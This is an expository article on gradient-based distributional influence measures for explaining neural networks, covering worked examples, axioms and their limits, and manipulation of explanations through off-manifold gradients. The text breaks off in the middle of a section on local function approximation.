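# Distributional influence measures in neural networks: choosing the inputs over which influence is averaged

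## What a distributional influence measure computes and what the user must choose

A distributional influence measure scores how strongly an input feature of a neural network, or a unit inside it, affects a chosen output. The score is an average of gradients. The user must choose the output, the part of the network to measure, and the inputs to average over. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the measure to explain image classifiers. The choice of inputs is easy to overlook because the formula is the same for any inputs, but a different choice can reverse the sign of the score.

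### The network as a function, and its gradient

A trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each label the photograph might get. The network's internal numbers, called parameters, change during training and stay fixed afterwards.

The partial derivative of an output with respect to one input number is the rate at which the output changes when that number rises slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these rates for all the input numbers, computed at one particular input. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) uses the gradient of a class probability to explain a single prediction. The sign of each entry gives the direction in which the probability moves when that input number increases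 slightly, and the absolute value gives the strength of the effect.

Gradients also take little compute. They need one or a few passes through the network, whereas methods that alter the features one at a time need at least one run per feature (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*).

Language models first turn each word into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. The derivative is taken with respect to the embedding because a word itself can't be increased by a small amount. TruLens' *Attribution Methods*, a documentation page for a software library that implements the measure, gives the embedding layer as an example of where to start in these models.

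### The quantity of interest

A network with hundreds of labels has hundreds of outputs, but computing a gradient requires a single number to differentiate, called the quantity of interest. The user might choose the "cat" score to study why the network labels an image a cat, or the "cat" score minus the "dog" score to study how it tells cats from dogs. TruLens' *Quantities of Interest* gives a similar example, in which the tyres may explain why an image is classified as a car, while the roof may explain why it is classified as a sedan and not a convertible.

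Leino and colleagues tried this on VGG16, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They looked for the most influential units in one of the middle layers for a picture labelled "sports car". When the quantity of interest was the "sports car" score, the top two units responded to a wheel and the side of the car. When it was the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score, the top unit responded to the region of the hard roof. The roof is also highlighted in most of the other cars they show, but they give no count beyond those pictures, so this is more an illustration than a test.

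Differences of this kind work for language too. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) studies how a language model matches a verb to its subject. Its quantity of interest is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one, such as "run" minus "runs" after "boys". Lu and colleagues also considered comparing all words of the correct number with all words of the incorrect number, but this made no meaningful difference in preliminary experiments. Two reasonable quantities can therefore sometimes give similar results, although a user only learns this by trying both.

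### The distribution of interest

The distribution of interest, written P, is a probability distribution over inputs that determines which inputs the explanation is about. TruLens' *Distributions of Interest* describes it as the set of samples over which the explanation should be faithful. The explanation is limited to these samples because the average includes no gradient from an input to which P assigns zero probability.

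Leino and colleagues pair the main choices of the distribution P with the questions they address. The user can put all the probability on one input to ask why the network classified it as it did. The average over this distribution, called a point mass, is just the gradient at that input. To ask what characterises a class for the network, the user can average over the inputs in that class, such as all the cat images. Leino and colleagues call the result the "essence" of the class. The user can also average over the whole population the model should handle, which in practice means a dataset, to ask what matters across all inputs. Spreading P evenly along a line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input gives a close relative of Integrated Gradients.

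With a quantity of interest f and a distribution P in hand, the definition for an input feature is

χᵢ(f, P) = ∫ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x) · P(x) dx = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)(x)], with x drawn from P.

The Greek letter χ (chi) stands for influence, and the subscript i for the feature being scored. The fraction ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the quantity of interest, f, changes when feature i alone increases, and the "(x)" after it means that the rate is measured at the input x. P(x) is the weight of that input. The integral adds up the weighted rates over all inputs, and E, for expectation, is shorthand for the same weighted average. The influence of feature i on f over P is therefore the average rate at which f changes as feature i increases, across inputs drawn from P. Leino and colleagues prove that this is the only measure that satisfies a short list of axioms.

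Later papers write the definition a little differently. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) separate the network f from the quantity of interest q and differentiate q(f(x)). They also write the distribution as D(x), since it depends on the input x being explained. This notation suits a neighbourhood of x or a line ending at x, but it is awkward for a class average, where D is the same for every x in the class.

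### A worked example

A function of two features is enough to show what P does. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂,

and read f as the network's score for class A. There are four records. Class A contains (1, 1) and (3, 1), with scores 1 and 3. Class B contains (1, −1) and (3, −1), with scores −1 and −3. A positive score therefore means class A and a negative score class B, and the model gets all four records right.

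The partial derivative of f is x₂ with respect to x₁ and x₁ with respect to x₂, so the gradient at any record is the record with its two entries swapped: (1, 1) at (1, 1), (1, 3) at (3, 1), (−1, 1) at (1, −1) and (−1, 3) at (3, −1). Averaging the gradients with equal weights gives the influences.

| Distribution of interest | Records in the average | Influence of x₁ | Influence of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
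| Point mass | (3, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Class A | (1, 1), (3, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Class B | (1, −1), (3, −1) | −1 | 2 |
| All records | all four | 0 | 2 |

Every row uses the same model and quantity of interest; only P differs. Someone who reads only the class A row would report that raising x₁ raises the score, someone who reads only the class B row would report that it lowers the score, and someone who reads only the bottom row might conclude that x₁ has no effect. Each number is correct for its own distribution. The bottom row is zero because two rates of +1 and two of −1 cancel, but the model is sensitive to x₁ at all four records.

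Gradients can cancel in this way on real data. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the flower *Iris versicolor* from a single class containing *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica*, then computed a gradient for each test flower. The gradients for setosa and virginica pointed in opposite directions, because setosa has smaller petals than versicolor and virginica has larger ones. An average over their shared class would therefore have combined opposite signs. They gave such cancellation as a reason to prefer explanations of single cases over an "ensemble view" of the whole dataset.

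The entries in the table also depend on the quantity of interest. If class B's score is −x₁·x₂, explaining that score instead changes the sign of every entry. Readers therefore need to know both f and P to interpret even the sign of a reported influence.

### The slice: scoring units inside the network

So far the features have been inputs. To score a hidden unit, the user cuts the network in two. The first part, h, turns the input x into a list of internal values z = h(x), the activations of the units at some layer. The second part, g, turns those values into the quantity of interest, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). Leino and colleagues call the pair of g and h a slice, and define the influence of hidden unit j as

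χⱼˢ(f, P) = ∫ (∂g/∂zⱼ)(h(x)) · P(x) dx.

The superscript s names the slice. The derivative is now that of g, the upper part of the network, with respect to the activation zⱼ, evaluated at h(x), the internal values that the input x produces at the chosen layer. P is still a distribution over inputs. The measure is thus the average, over inputs drawn from P, of how fast the quantity of interest rises when unit j alone becomes more active.

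The worked example has a convenient slice because x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4. Let h compute the hidden units z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let g(z) = (z₁² − z₂²)/4. The derivatives of g with respect to z₁ and z₂ are z₁/2 and −z₂/2. The influences of the two hidden units are (1.5, −0.5) over class A, (0.5, −1.5) over class B, and (1, −1) over all four records.

Over all the records, x₁ has influence zero, while both hidden units that it feeds have influence of size one. Raising x₁ raises z₁ and z₂ equally. On average, raising z₁ increases the score exactly as fast as raising z₂ decreases it, so the effects cancel when they are added together at the input. A cut at the hidden layer keeps the two effects separate. Leino and colleagues looked inside image classifiers for a related reason. The same learned concept can appear at different pixels in different photographs, so an average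 over pixels tends to blur it, and they expected units at a higher layer to respond more consistently.

TruLens uses these words slightly differently from the paper. In its *attribution parameterization*, a "cut" divides the network into two parts, and a "slice" is the section between two cuts. The scores are for the units at the first cut, and the quantity of interest is computed from the second, which need not be the network's final output.

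More importantly, the library's class for internal influence multiplies each gradient by the unit's activation by default. In TruLens, this step is called a conversion from "influence space" to "attribution space". Influence is a sensitivity, while attribution is the share of the output credited to a feature. At the record (3, 1), the influences are 1 and 3, but multiplying them by the feature values gives 3 for both. To compute the quantity in the 2018 definition, the user has to turn the multiplication off.

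### Influence functions answer a different question

The similar name "influence function" belongs to a technique for tracing a prediction back to training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took it from robust statistics. They ask how the loss on a test example, the penalty for a wrong prediction, would change if one training example had counted slightly more. For a training example t and a test example t′, their answer is

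−∇L(t′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(t),

where L is the loss, ∇ is its gradient with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The raised T turns the first gradient on its side so that the product is a single number. Dropping a training example amounts to giving it a weight change of −1/n, with n the number of training examples, so the formula estimates the effect of removal without any retraining. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang compared these estimates with real retraining for the 500 most influential training examples, and the two matched closely.

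Here the derivatives run through the parameters and the scores belong to training examples, whereas distributional influence holds the parameters fixed and scores features or units. For example, the function x₁·x₂ was never trained, so it has no training examples to score, but every entry in the table above is still defined. The two methods can be confused because a training set may also serve as the sample that stands in for P. In that case it only supplies inputs at which to take gradients.

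*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) draws the same contrast for text, between heatmaps over the words of an input and scores for training examples. A positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Zhang and colleagues classify influence functions as data attribution. The input version of distributional influence would fall under their feature attribution, and the hidden-unit version under component attribution. Captum, a widely used interpretability library, uses "influence" in both senses. Its *API Reference* lists "Internal Influence" among its methods for scoring layers, while its *Influential Examples* uses "influence score" for the effect of training examples on test examples.

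### Where the measure came from

Anupam Datta and Shayak Sen, two of the 2018 authors, had earlier worked on influence in systems that decide about people. In *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, Datta, Datta and colleagues took a set of points that an unknown classifier had sorted into two types and derived from axioms a unique score for each feature. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Datta, Sen and Zick then introduced the phrase "quantity of interest" and a family of measures known as QII.

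Their example is a moving company that uses a classifier to help with hiring. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated, and the classifier approves 20% of the women. An analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, and the number of approvals stays the same. The analyst then does this with lifting ability, and women's hiring goes up by 20%. So the classifier was relying on lifting ability, which a mere correlation between gender and hiring could not have revealed. In symbols, the influence of input i is

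Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ),

the quantity of interest on the real records minus the same quantity after an independent random draw Uᵢ has replaced input i.

QII involves no derivative, so it works on any system that an analyst can run and observe. But replacing one feature often leaves the output unchanged. Datta and colleagues checked 19,537 people in an income dataset and found that for more than half of them, no single feature influenced the classifier's decision. They therefore also measured the influence of sets of features and divided the joint effect among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that averages what each member adds to the others.

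Random replacement and gradients can give different influences even on the small example above. The average score over class A is 2. Replacing x₁ with a random draw from the four records leaves that average unchanged, so the QII of x₁ is 0. Replacing x₂ lowers it to 0, so the QII of x₂ is 2. The gradient average over class A was (1, 2), which gives x₁ a nonzero influence because each score would still rise if x₁ rose.

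Leino and colleagues kept QII's reliance on axioms and the freedom to choose a quantity of interest. They replaced random substitution with the gradient, which requires access to the internals of a differentiable model but also lets them measure the influence of hidden units. They also separated the score being explained from the group of inputs, which QII had combined. In the hiring example, QII's quantity of interest is "the fraction of women approved", which includes the group. In distributional influence, the score is f and the group is P, so a user can change either one without changing the other.

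## Justifying the average gradient from axioms

The plain average is one way to turn gradients into a score for each feature. A user could also take the median gradient, average the absolute values, or multiply each gradient by the feature's value. Leino and colleagues justify the plain average by stating axioms, which are properties an influence measure should have, and proving that no other measure satisfies them all. Three axioms cover input features, and two more extend the result to hidden units.

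The theorem for input features holds, but Leino and colleagues overstate what one of the axioms guarantees. They write that it makes the measure depend only on how the model behaves where the data lie. However, when some features are redundant, two models can give the same output on every record and still have very different influences.

### Three axioms for input features

Linear agreement concerns models that multiply each feature by a fixed coefficient and add up the results. In such a model, the influence of a feature is its coefficient, whatever the distribution P:

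if f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, then χᵢ(f, P) = αᵢ.

For example, in f = 2x₁ − 3x₂, raising x₁ by one unit always adds 2 to the output, so x₁ has influence 2 and x₂ has influence −3.

Distributional marginality requires feature i to have the same influence in two functions, f₁ and f₂, if their partial derivatives with respect to i are equal at every input that P can produce (formally, with probability 1). It adapts the marginality principle from cooperative game theory, which makes an input's importance depend only on its own contribution to the output. The original principle applies only when the two derivatives are equal at all inputs. Distributional marginality is more demanding because it also applies when they are equal only on inputs from P, although Leino and colleagues call it weaker.

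Distribution linearity says that if P is a mixture of other distributions, the influence over P is the same mixture of their influences. For two distributions A and B with weights w and 1 − w,

χᵢ(f, wA + (1 − w)B) = w·χᵢ(f, A) + (1 − w)·χᵢ(f, B).

The four records of the running example, f = x₁·x₂, are half class A and half class B. The influences of the two features are (1, 2) over class A and (−1, 2) over class B. Weighting the classes equally gives (0, 2), which matches the average over all four records. If class A made up 90% of the population instead, the influences would be (0.8, 2). The axiom therefore gives rare inputs little weight. It also means that if a measure assigns x₁ an influence of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, these must cancel to zero over an equal mixture.

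### Why only the average gradient satisfies all three

Theorem 1 states that the average gradient is the only measure that satisfies these three axioms. The proof starts with the point mass Pₐ at a single input a. The function f may be very complicated, so the proof swaps it for a simple linear stand-in,

ℓ(x) = (∂f/∂xᵢ)(a) · xᵢ.

The coefficient of xᵢ in ℓ is a constant, the partial derivative of f with respect to xᵢ at a. By linear agreement, feature i has exactly this influence on ℓ. Pₐ puts all its probability on a, where f and ℓ have the same derivative with respect to xᵢ, so by distributional marginality feature i has the same influence on f as on ℓ. Influence at a single input must therefore equal the partial derivative there.

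In the running example, the gradient at (3, 1) is (1, 3), so the stand-ins there are 1·x₁ for the first feature and 3·x₂ for the second.

The rest of the proof builds P out of point masses. A dataset of n records is a mixture of n point masses with weight 1/n each, and a continuous distribution is a mixture of infinitely many. Distribution linearity then gives

χᵢ(f, P) = ∫ P(a) · χᵢ(f, Pₐ) da = ∫ P(a) · (∂f/∂xᵢ)(a) da,

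which is the definition of distributional influence.

The average gradient also satisfies the axioms. A linear function has the same derivative everywhere, so its average derivative is the coefficient. Two derivatives that are equal on P have equal averages over P. The average over a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of their averages.

The proof relies mostly on distributional marginality. For a point mass, this axiom makes influence depend on the function only through its derivative at that point. Someone who thinks a derivative is the wrong measure of influence will therefore reject the axiom and has no reason to accept the theorem.

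### What each axiom excludes

Four other measures each satisfy two of the axioms and fail the third.

| Measure, taken over P | Linear agreement | Distributional marginality | Distribution linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | yes | yes | yes |
| Average absolute gradient | no | yes | yes |
| Average of gradient times input | no | yes | yes |
| Median gradient | yes | yes | no |
| Average effect of raising the feature by 1 | yes | no | yes |

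The average absolute gradient fails because it drops the sign. For f = −2x₁ it gives 2, while the coefficient is −2. Users sometimes choose absolute or squared gradients because values without signs can't cancel.

Gradient times input fails as a measure of influence because it depends on the size of the feature. For f = 2x₁ at x₁ = 3, it gives 6, while the gradient is 2. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) starts from different axioms, including completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output from a baseline. On a linear model, these axioms lead to gradient times input. The two results are compatible because the gradient measures a feature's influence, while gradient times input gives its attribution.

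A practical drawback of choosing the rate is that influence depends on units. If a loan model takes income in dollars, the influence of income is a thousand times smaller than if the same model takes it in thousands of dollars, whereas gradient times input is the same in both cases. Ranking features by influence therefore only makes sense if the features are on comparable scales.

The median gradient violates distribution linearity, although the equal mixture in the running example doesn't show it. There, the median for x₁ is 1 in class A, −1 in class B and 0 over all four records, which is the average of the two class medians. But if class A has three quarters of the weight, the minority class has no effect on the median over the mixture, which is 1, while the weighted average of the class medians is ¾ − ¼ = ½.

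A measure that raises a feature by a whole unit fails distributional marginality because it depends on the function's values away from the record. The functions x₁² and 2x₁ both have derivative 2 at x₁ = 1, but going from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the first and 2 to the second. This exclusion is the easiest to dispute, because an applicant may want to know what an extra $10,000 of income would do, and a derivative may predict that poorly.

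*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) found a gap in the uniqueness proof for Integrated Gradients, a related method that averages gradients along a line from a baseline to an input. The proof relied on a borrowed theorem that did not apply to deep networks without an additional axiom. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) then derived the method from other axioms. One of these axioms compares partial derivatives along the line, much as distributional marginality compares them over P. The proof of Theorem 1 uses no borrowed theorems and is short enough to check by hand.

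Different axioms can produce a very different measure. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) derives a measure for labelled datasets, and one of its axioms is that no feature should have influence, on average, if the labels are random. When the dataset has a single record, this measure gives every feature zero influence, while distributional influence gives the gradient at that record.

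### Extending the result to hidden units

By Lemma 1, the influence of a hidden unit is the same whether the user averages over inputs or over the activations those inputs produce. The slice of the running example has z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and g(z) = (z₁² − z₂²)/4, and the two class A records produce the activations (2, 0) and (4, 2). At these activations, the derivatives of g are (1, 0) and (2, −1), which average to (1.5, −0.5), the same influences as before. A user who has stored the activations therefore needs only the upper part of the network to compute the influences.

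The axiom of slice invariance requires unit j to have the same influence in two slices if both compute j in the same way and respond in the same way when j alone changes. For example, the lower part could compute z₂ = 2(x₁ − x₂), with the upper part adjusted to (z₁² − z₂²/4)/4. The derivative with respect to z₁ is still z₁/2, so rescaling z₂ does not change the influence of z₁.

But a unit's influence does depend on what the other units in its slice compute. If the second unit is x₂ itself, the upper part becomes (z₁ − z₂)·z₂, and the derivative with respect to z₁ is x₂. Its average over class A is 1 instead of 1.5. The average changes because z₁ now varies with x₂ held fixed, whereas before x₁ − x₂ was held fixed. Slice invariance doesn't apply, since the two upper parts respond differently to the same change in z₁.

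Preprocessing, the fifth axiom, links hidden units to inputs. If a feature can be computed exactly from the other features on all the data, a developer could remove it from the inputs and let a hidden unit compute it. The axiom requires this hidden unit to have the same influence as the feature it replaces. For example, suppose a model computes −4x₁ + 5x₂ and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. A second model could receive only x₁, copy it into a hidden unit z, and compute −4x₁ + 5z. The axiom gives z influence 5 because x₂ had influence 5 in the first model.

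For any hidden unit j, the proof of Theorem 2 builds a new slice that contains all the original inputs plus unit j. By slice invariance, unit j has the same influence there as in the original slice. Since the inputs determine unit j, the proof can use preprocessing to treat it as one more input of the upper part. The formula for input influence and Lemma 1 then give its influence as the average of ∂g/∂zⱼ.

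Slice invariance and preprocessing are not enough to single out the measure, although Leino and colleagues state the theorem as if they were. A measure that scores every input and every unit at zero satisfies both. The proof also relies on the formula from Theorem 1, so the result for hidden units needs all five axioms.

### Equal outputs with different gradients

Leino and colleagues argue that distributional marginality matters because a deep network behaves unpredictably outside the data manifold, the surface in input space on or near which the data lie. They hold that the axiom makes influence depend only on the model's behaviour on that surface.

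The example from the preprocessing axiom shows the problem. Suppose every record has x₂ = x₁, and compare

f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = −4x₁ + 5x₂.

On every record, f₂ equals −4x₁ + 5x₁ = x₁, so the two models always give the same output. But the gradient of f₁ is (1, 0) and the gradient of f₂ is (−4, 5). Since both models are linear, these gradients are also their influences over any P.

The difference arises because a partial derivative changes one feature and holds the other fixed. Increasing x₁ slightly from the record (2, 2) gives (2.1, 2), which no longer satisfies x₂ = x₁. There f₁ rises to 2.1, while f₂ falls to 1.6. Distributional marginality requires equal influence when the derivatives are equal on the data, but equal outputs on the data don't guarantee equal derivatives. Although the measure takes gradients only at inputs from P, these gradients can depend on the model's outputs just off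 the data.

The claim does hold if the data fill the space in every direction, because two smooth functions that agree throughout a region also have the same derivatives there. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests both situations with four gradient methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, a time-series version of Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input. When the second feature was a multiple of the first plus random noise, all four methods distinguished a model that used the first feature from one that didn't. Without the noise, all four gave the first feature a score of 0 in one model and 0.20 or 0.25 in another, although the two models had identical outputs on the data.

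The paper treats this as a failure and proposes a condition called on-manifold evaluation, which requires identical scores for any two models that agree wherever the data lie. But the paper's two models are linear, as are f₁ and f₂, so linear agreement requires their scores to differ. No measure can satisfy both conditions when one feature is an exact multiple of another, so the user has to decide which condition to give up.

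### How ordinary training leaves gradients undetermined

Training can easily produce a model like f₂. Suppose a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ learns to output x₁ by gradient descent. Each step changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature. Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal, both weights change by the same amount. Training therefore brings their sum to 1 but leaves the difference between them at its random starting value. Weights that start at (0.5, −0.5) end at (1, 0), which is f₁, and weights that start at (−4.5, 4.5) end at (−4, 5), which is f₂.

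Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that something similar happens in a small neural network. They assume that the data lie in a flat subspace and that only the first layer of weights is trained. Weights that point away from the subspace then keep their random initial values. With high probability, the part of the gradient pointing away from the data has length at least

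√(kℓ / 2md),

where k of the m hidden units are active at the input, and ℓ of the d dimensions of the input space point away from the data. With half of the units active and half of the dimensions off the data, the bound is about 0.35. Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large weights during training, reduces this part of the gradient. In the linear example, starting from (0, 0) would give (0.5, 0.5).

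Real data only approximately fit this picture. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values per image, the number is 98. Most directions in these input spaces therefore have little variation for a network to learn from.

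Hidden layers have the same problem, since the upper part of a network only receives the activations that the lower part produces. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, argue that the response to any other pattern of activations depends on the random initial weights. They also found that training reduces the problem. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the gradients with respect to hidden units became increasingly concentrated in the directions in which the activations vary, although describing the gradients still took substantially more directions than describing the activations. The influences of hidden units in a trained network are therefore probably not arbitrary, but part of each score may still reflect the initial weights.

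### Manipulating explanations through off-data gradients

A developer can also exploit these undetermined gradients. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that for any classifier with bounded gradients, there is another that gives the same outputs on the whole data manifold but has almost any gradients the developer wants. If every gradient entry is scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the average squared difference between the new gradient and the target gradient is at most d/D, where d is the number of directions in which the data vary and D is the number of entries in each input. For d = 50 and D = 1,000, the bound is 0.05.

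Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The gradient is (0.9, 0.1), which shows that the model relies mostly on gender. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on taxes, so gender's influence looks negligible next to the other two, even though it is still 0.9.

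Anders and colleagues also manipulated image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the clothing dataset FashionMNIST. They trained a new network to copy each original's outputs while producing explanations that look like the number 42. The explanations closely resembled the target, with a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is identical, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percent. The manipulation also worked on test images not used in training. Averaging over P does not remove the manipulation, because every image had the same target and the average explanation therefore also looks like a 42.

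Their remedy is to keep only the part of each gradient that points along the data manifold. This gives (0.5, 0.5) for both f₁ and f₂. In the image experiments, the original and manipulated networks had similar explanations after this projection. The projected explanations were also harder to manipulate, even when training targeted them directly. The difficulty is finding the directions of the manifold, which for CIFAR-10 required training a separate network and took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

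More recent work treats the problem as unresolved. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes similar attacks on LIME and SHAP, which query a model at altered inputs, and also recommends restricting queries to the data manifold. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicates an attack in which models use a protected feature, such as race, to make predictions on real data, while the explanations point to harmless features. It looks for metrics that can detect such explanations.

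Gradients can also change for a reason unrelated to the manifold, even when predictions stay the same. The probabilities a classifier computes from its raw class scores depend only on the differences between those scores. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function to every raw score can change each score's gradient arbitrarily while leaving the loss unchanged. An easy solution is to use a difference between scores, such as the "cat" score minus the "dog" score, as the quantity of interest, because the added function cancels.

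### Off-data sensitivity as a real property of the model

One reply is that f₁ and f₂ really are different models. If someone raises x₁ alone, f₁ goes up and f₂ goes down, and the gradients correctly reflect this. A typing error, a broken sensor or an attack can produce such inputs in practice. Melamed and colleagues show that in their setting, when enough dimensions point away from the data, a change in those directions that is small compared with the input can flip the predicted label, and the same change works for many inputs. An explanation restricted to the data manifold would miss this weakness.

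Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal argument for the same position. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world, so an explanation should describe what happens when the inputs change. They consider the model f = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. If a Shapley-value method accounts for this correlation, x₂ = 1 gets a score of 0.25 because it implies that x₁ = 1, even though the model never uses x₂. If the method varies the features independently, x₂ gets zero. Projecting the gradient onto the manifold has the same drawback, since it gives x₂ an influence of 0.5 on f₁.

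Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between scores that ignore correlations among features and scores that account for them should depend on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. Predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from scores that ignored correlations. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response caused by 40 out of 1,000 genes. The scores that accounted for correlations identified more of the true causes, because the model used some genes from correlated groups but not others that were equally informative. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

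Distributional influence is "true to the model" because linear agreement ties it to the model's coefficients. This suits a user who wants to know how the model responds to changed inputs, but it can mislead one who wants to know which features carry information about the outcome.

When the user knows how the features depend on each other, they can also use the gradients to calculate what happens when the features change together. Raising x₁ and x₂ by the same amount changes both f₁ and f₂ at a rate of 1. An extra unit of income brings 0.4 units of taxes, so the score in the bank's manipulated model changes by 400.1 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 0.1. This is much smaller than the 0.9 for gender, so the discrimination is visible again. For images, nobody can write down such dependencies, so the user has to estimate them from the data, as Anders and colleagues did.

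## Explaining one input with a point or a small neighbourhood

To explain a network's output for one particular input, the user can put all the probability on that input, which gives the plain gradient, or spread it over a small neighbourhood. Spreading it with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution gives a method called SmoothGrad. In both cases, the scores are the weights of the linear model that matches the network's gradients as closely as possible over the chosen distribution P. The variance of those gradients measures how close the match is, and so whether one score per feature is an adequate summary.

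### Plain gradients and SmoothGrad

If the distribution is a point mass at an input x₀, the influences are the partial derivatives at x₀. For an image, researchers usually display them as a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map. These maps tend to be noisy. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) includes a photograph of a gazelle whose saliency map only roughly matches the regions a person would pick out.

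They suspected that the gradient fluctuates over tiny distances. In one example, they added noise too faint to see and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel as the image changed from the original to the noisy version. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives changed considerably. Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so the slope of such a network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

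SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

(1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x₀ + ξₖ), with each ξₖ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that every feature receives independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Lu and colleagues point out in their paper on the language model BERT that, with enough copies, the result approaches the distributional influence over a Gaussian centred on x₀. As σ shrinks to zero, the result approaches the plain gradient.

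In the running example, f = x₁·x₂, noise moves the record (3, 1) to (3 + ξ₁, 1 + ξ₂), where the gradient is (1 + ξ₂, 3 + ξ₁). The noise has mean zero, so SmoothGrad gives (1, 3) at any noise width, the same as the plain gradient. The two methods differ only if the gradient changes nonlinearly around the input, as it does in most networks.

Smilkov and colleagues found that maps of absolute scores looked clearer for ImageNet photographs. One possible reason is that a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign.

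### The average gradient as the best single vector

Suppose a user has to summarise all the gradients over P with one vector w. A natural measure of the error is the expected squared distance

E‖∇f(x) − w‖²,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries of a vector. Let m = E[∇f(x)] be the average gradient. Writing ∇f − w as (∇f − m) + (m − w) and expanding the square gives

E‖∇f − w‖² = E‖∇f − m‖² + ‖m − w‖².

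The cross term in the expansion, 2(m − w)·E[∇f − m], is zero because m is the average of ∇f. Of the two remaining terms, only ‖m − w‖² depends on w, and it is zero when w = m, so for any P the average gradient is the best single vector. The remaining error, E‖∇f − m‖², is the sum of the variances of the partial derivatives.

A linear model w·x + b has gradient w everywhere, so the average gradient also gives the weights of the linear model that best matches the gradients of f. The constant b does not affect the gradient, so the user has to set it separately.

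| Distribution of interest | Average gradient | Variance for x₁ | Variance for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass at (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian around (3, 1) | (1, 3) | σ² | σ² |
| Class A | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| All four records | (0, 2) | 1 | 1 |

Within class A, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 at both records, so the score of 1 is exact for each. Over all four records, the derivatives cancel to a score of 0, but their variance is 1. If the model's output did not depend on x₁, the score and the variance would both be 0, so the nonzero variance shows that the score of 0 comes from cancellation.

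A point mass contains only one gradient, so its variance is always zero, and this is no evidence that the gradient describes nearby inputs. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine what a user can learn from a single gradient. They start with all the functions the model could be, given its prediction at x₀, and call an explanation informative if it narrows these to a less complex set. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, the gradient at one input is not informative, because the function could still do almost anything a short distance away.

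The gradient becomes informative if the user knows that the model has small gradients and little curvature, or if the developer attests that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. Low gradient variance over a Gaussian is weaker evidence, because an average can hide rare exceptions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) defines a local explanation as a simple model together with the neighbourhood where it applies.

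### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove the best-fit result for SmoothGrad and place it in a wider framework called local function approximation. They show that eight popular methods all fit a simple model g to the network f around an input x₀, by solving

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], over all g in G, with ξ drawn from Z.

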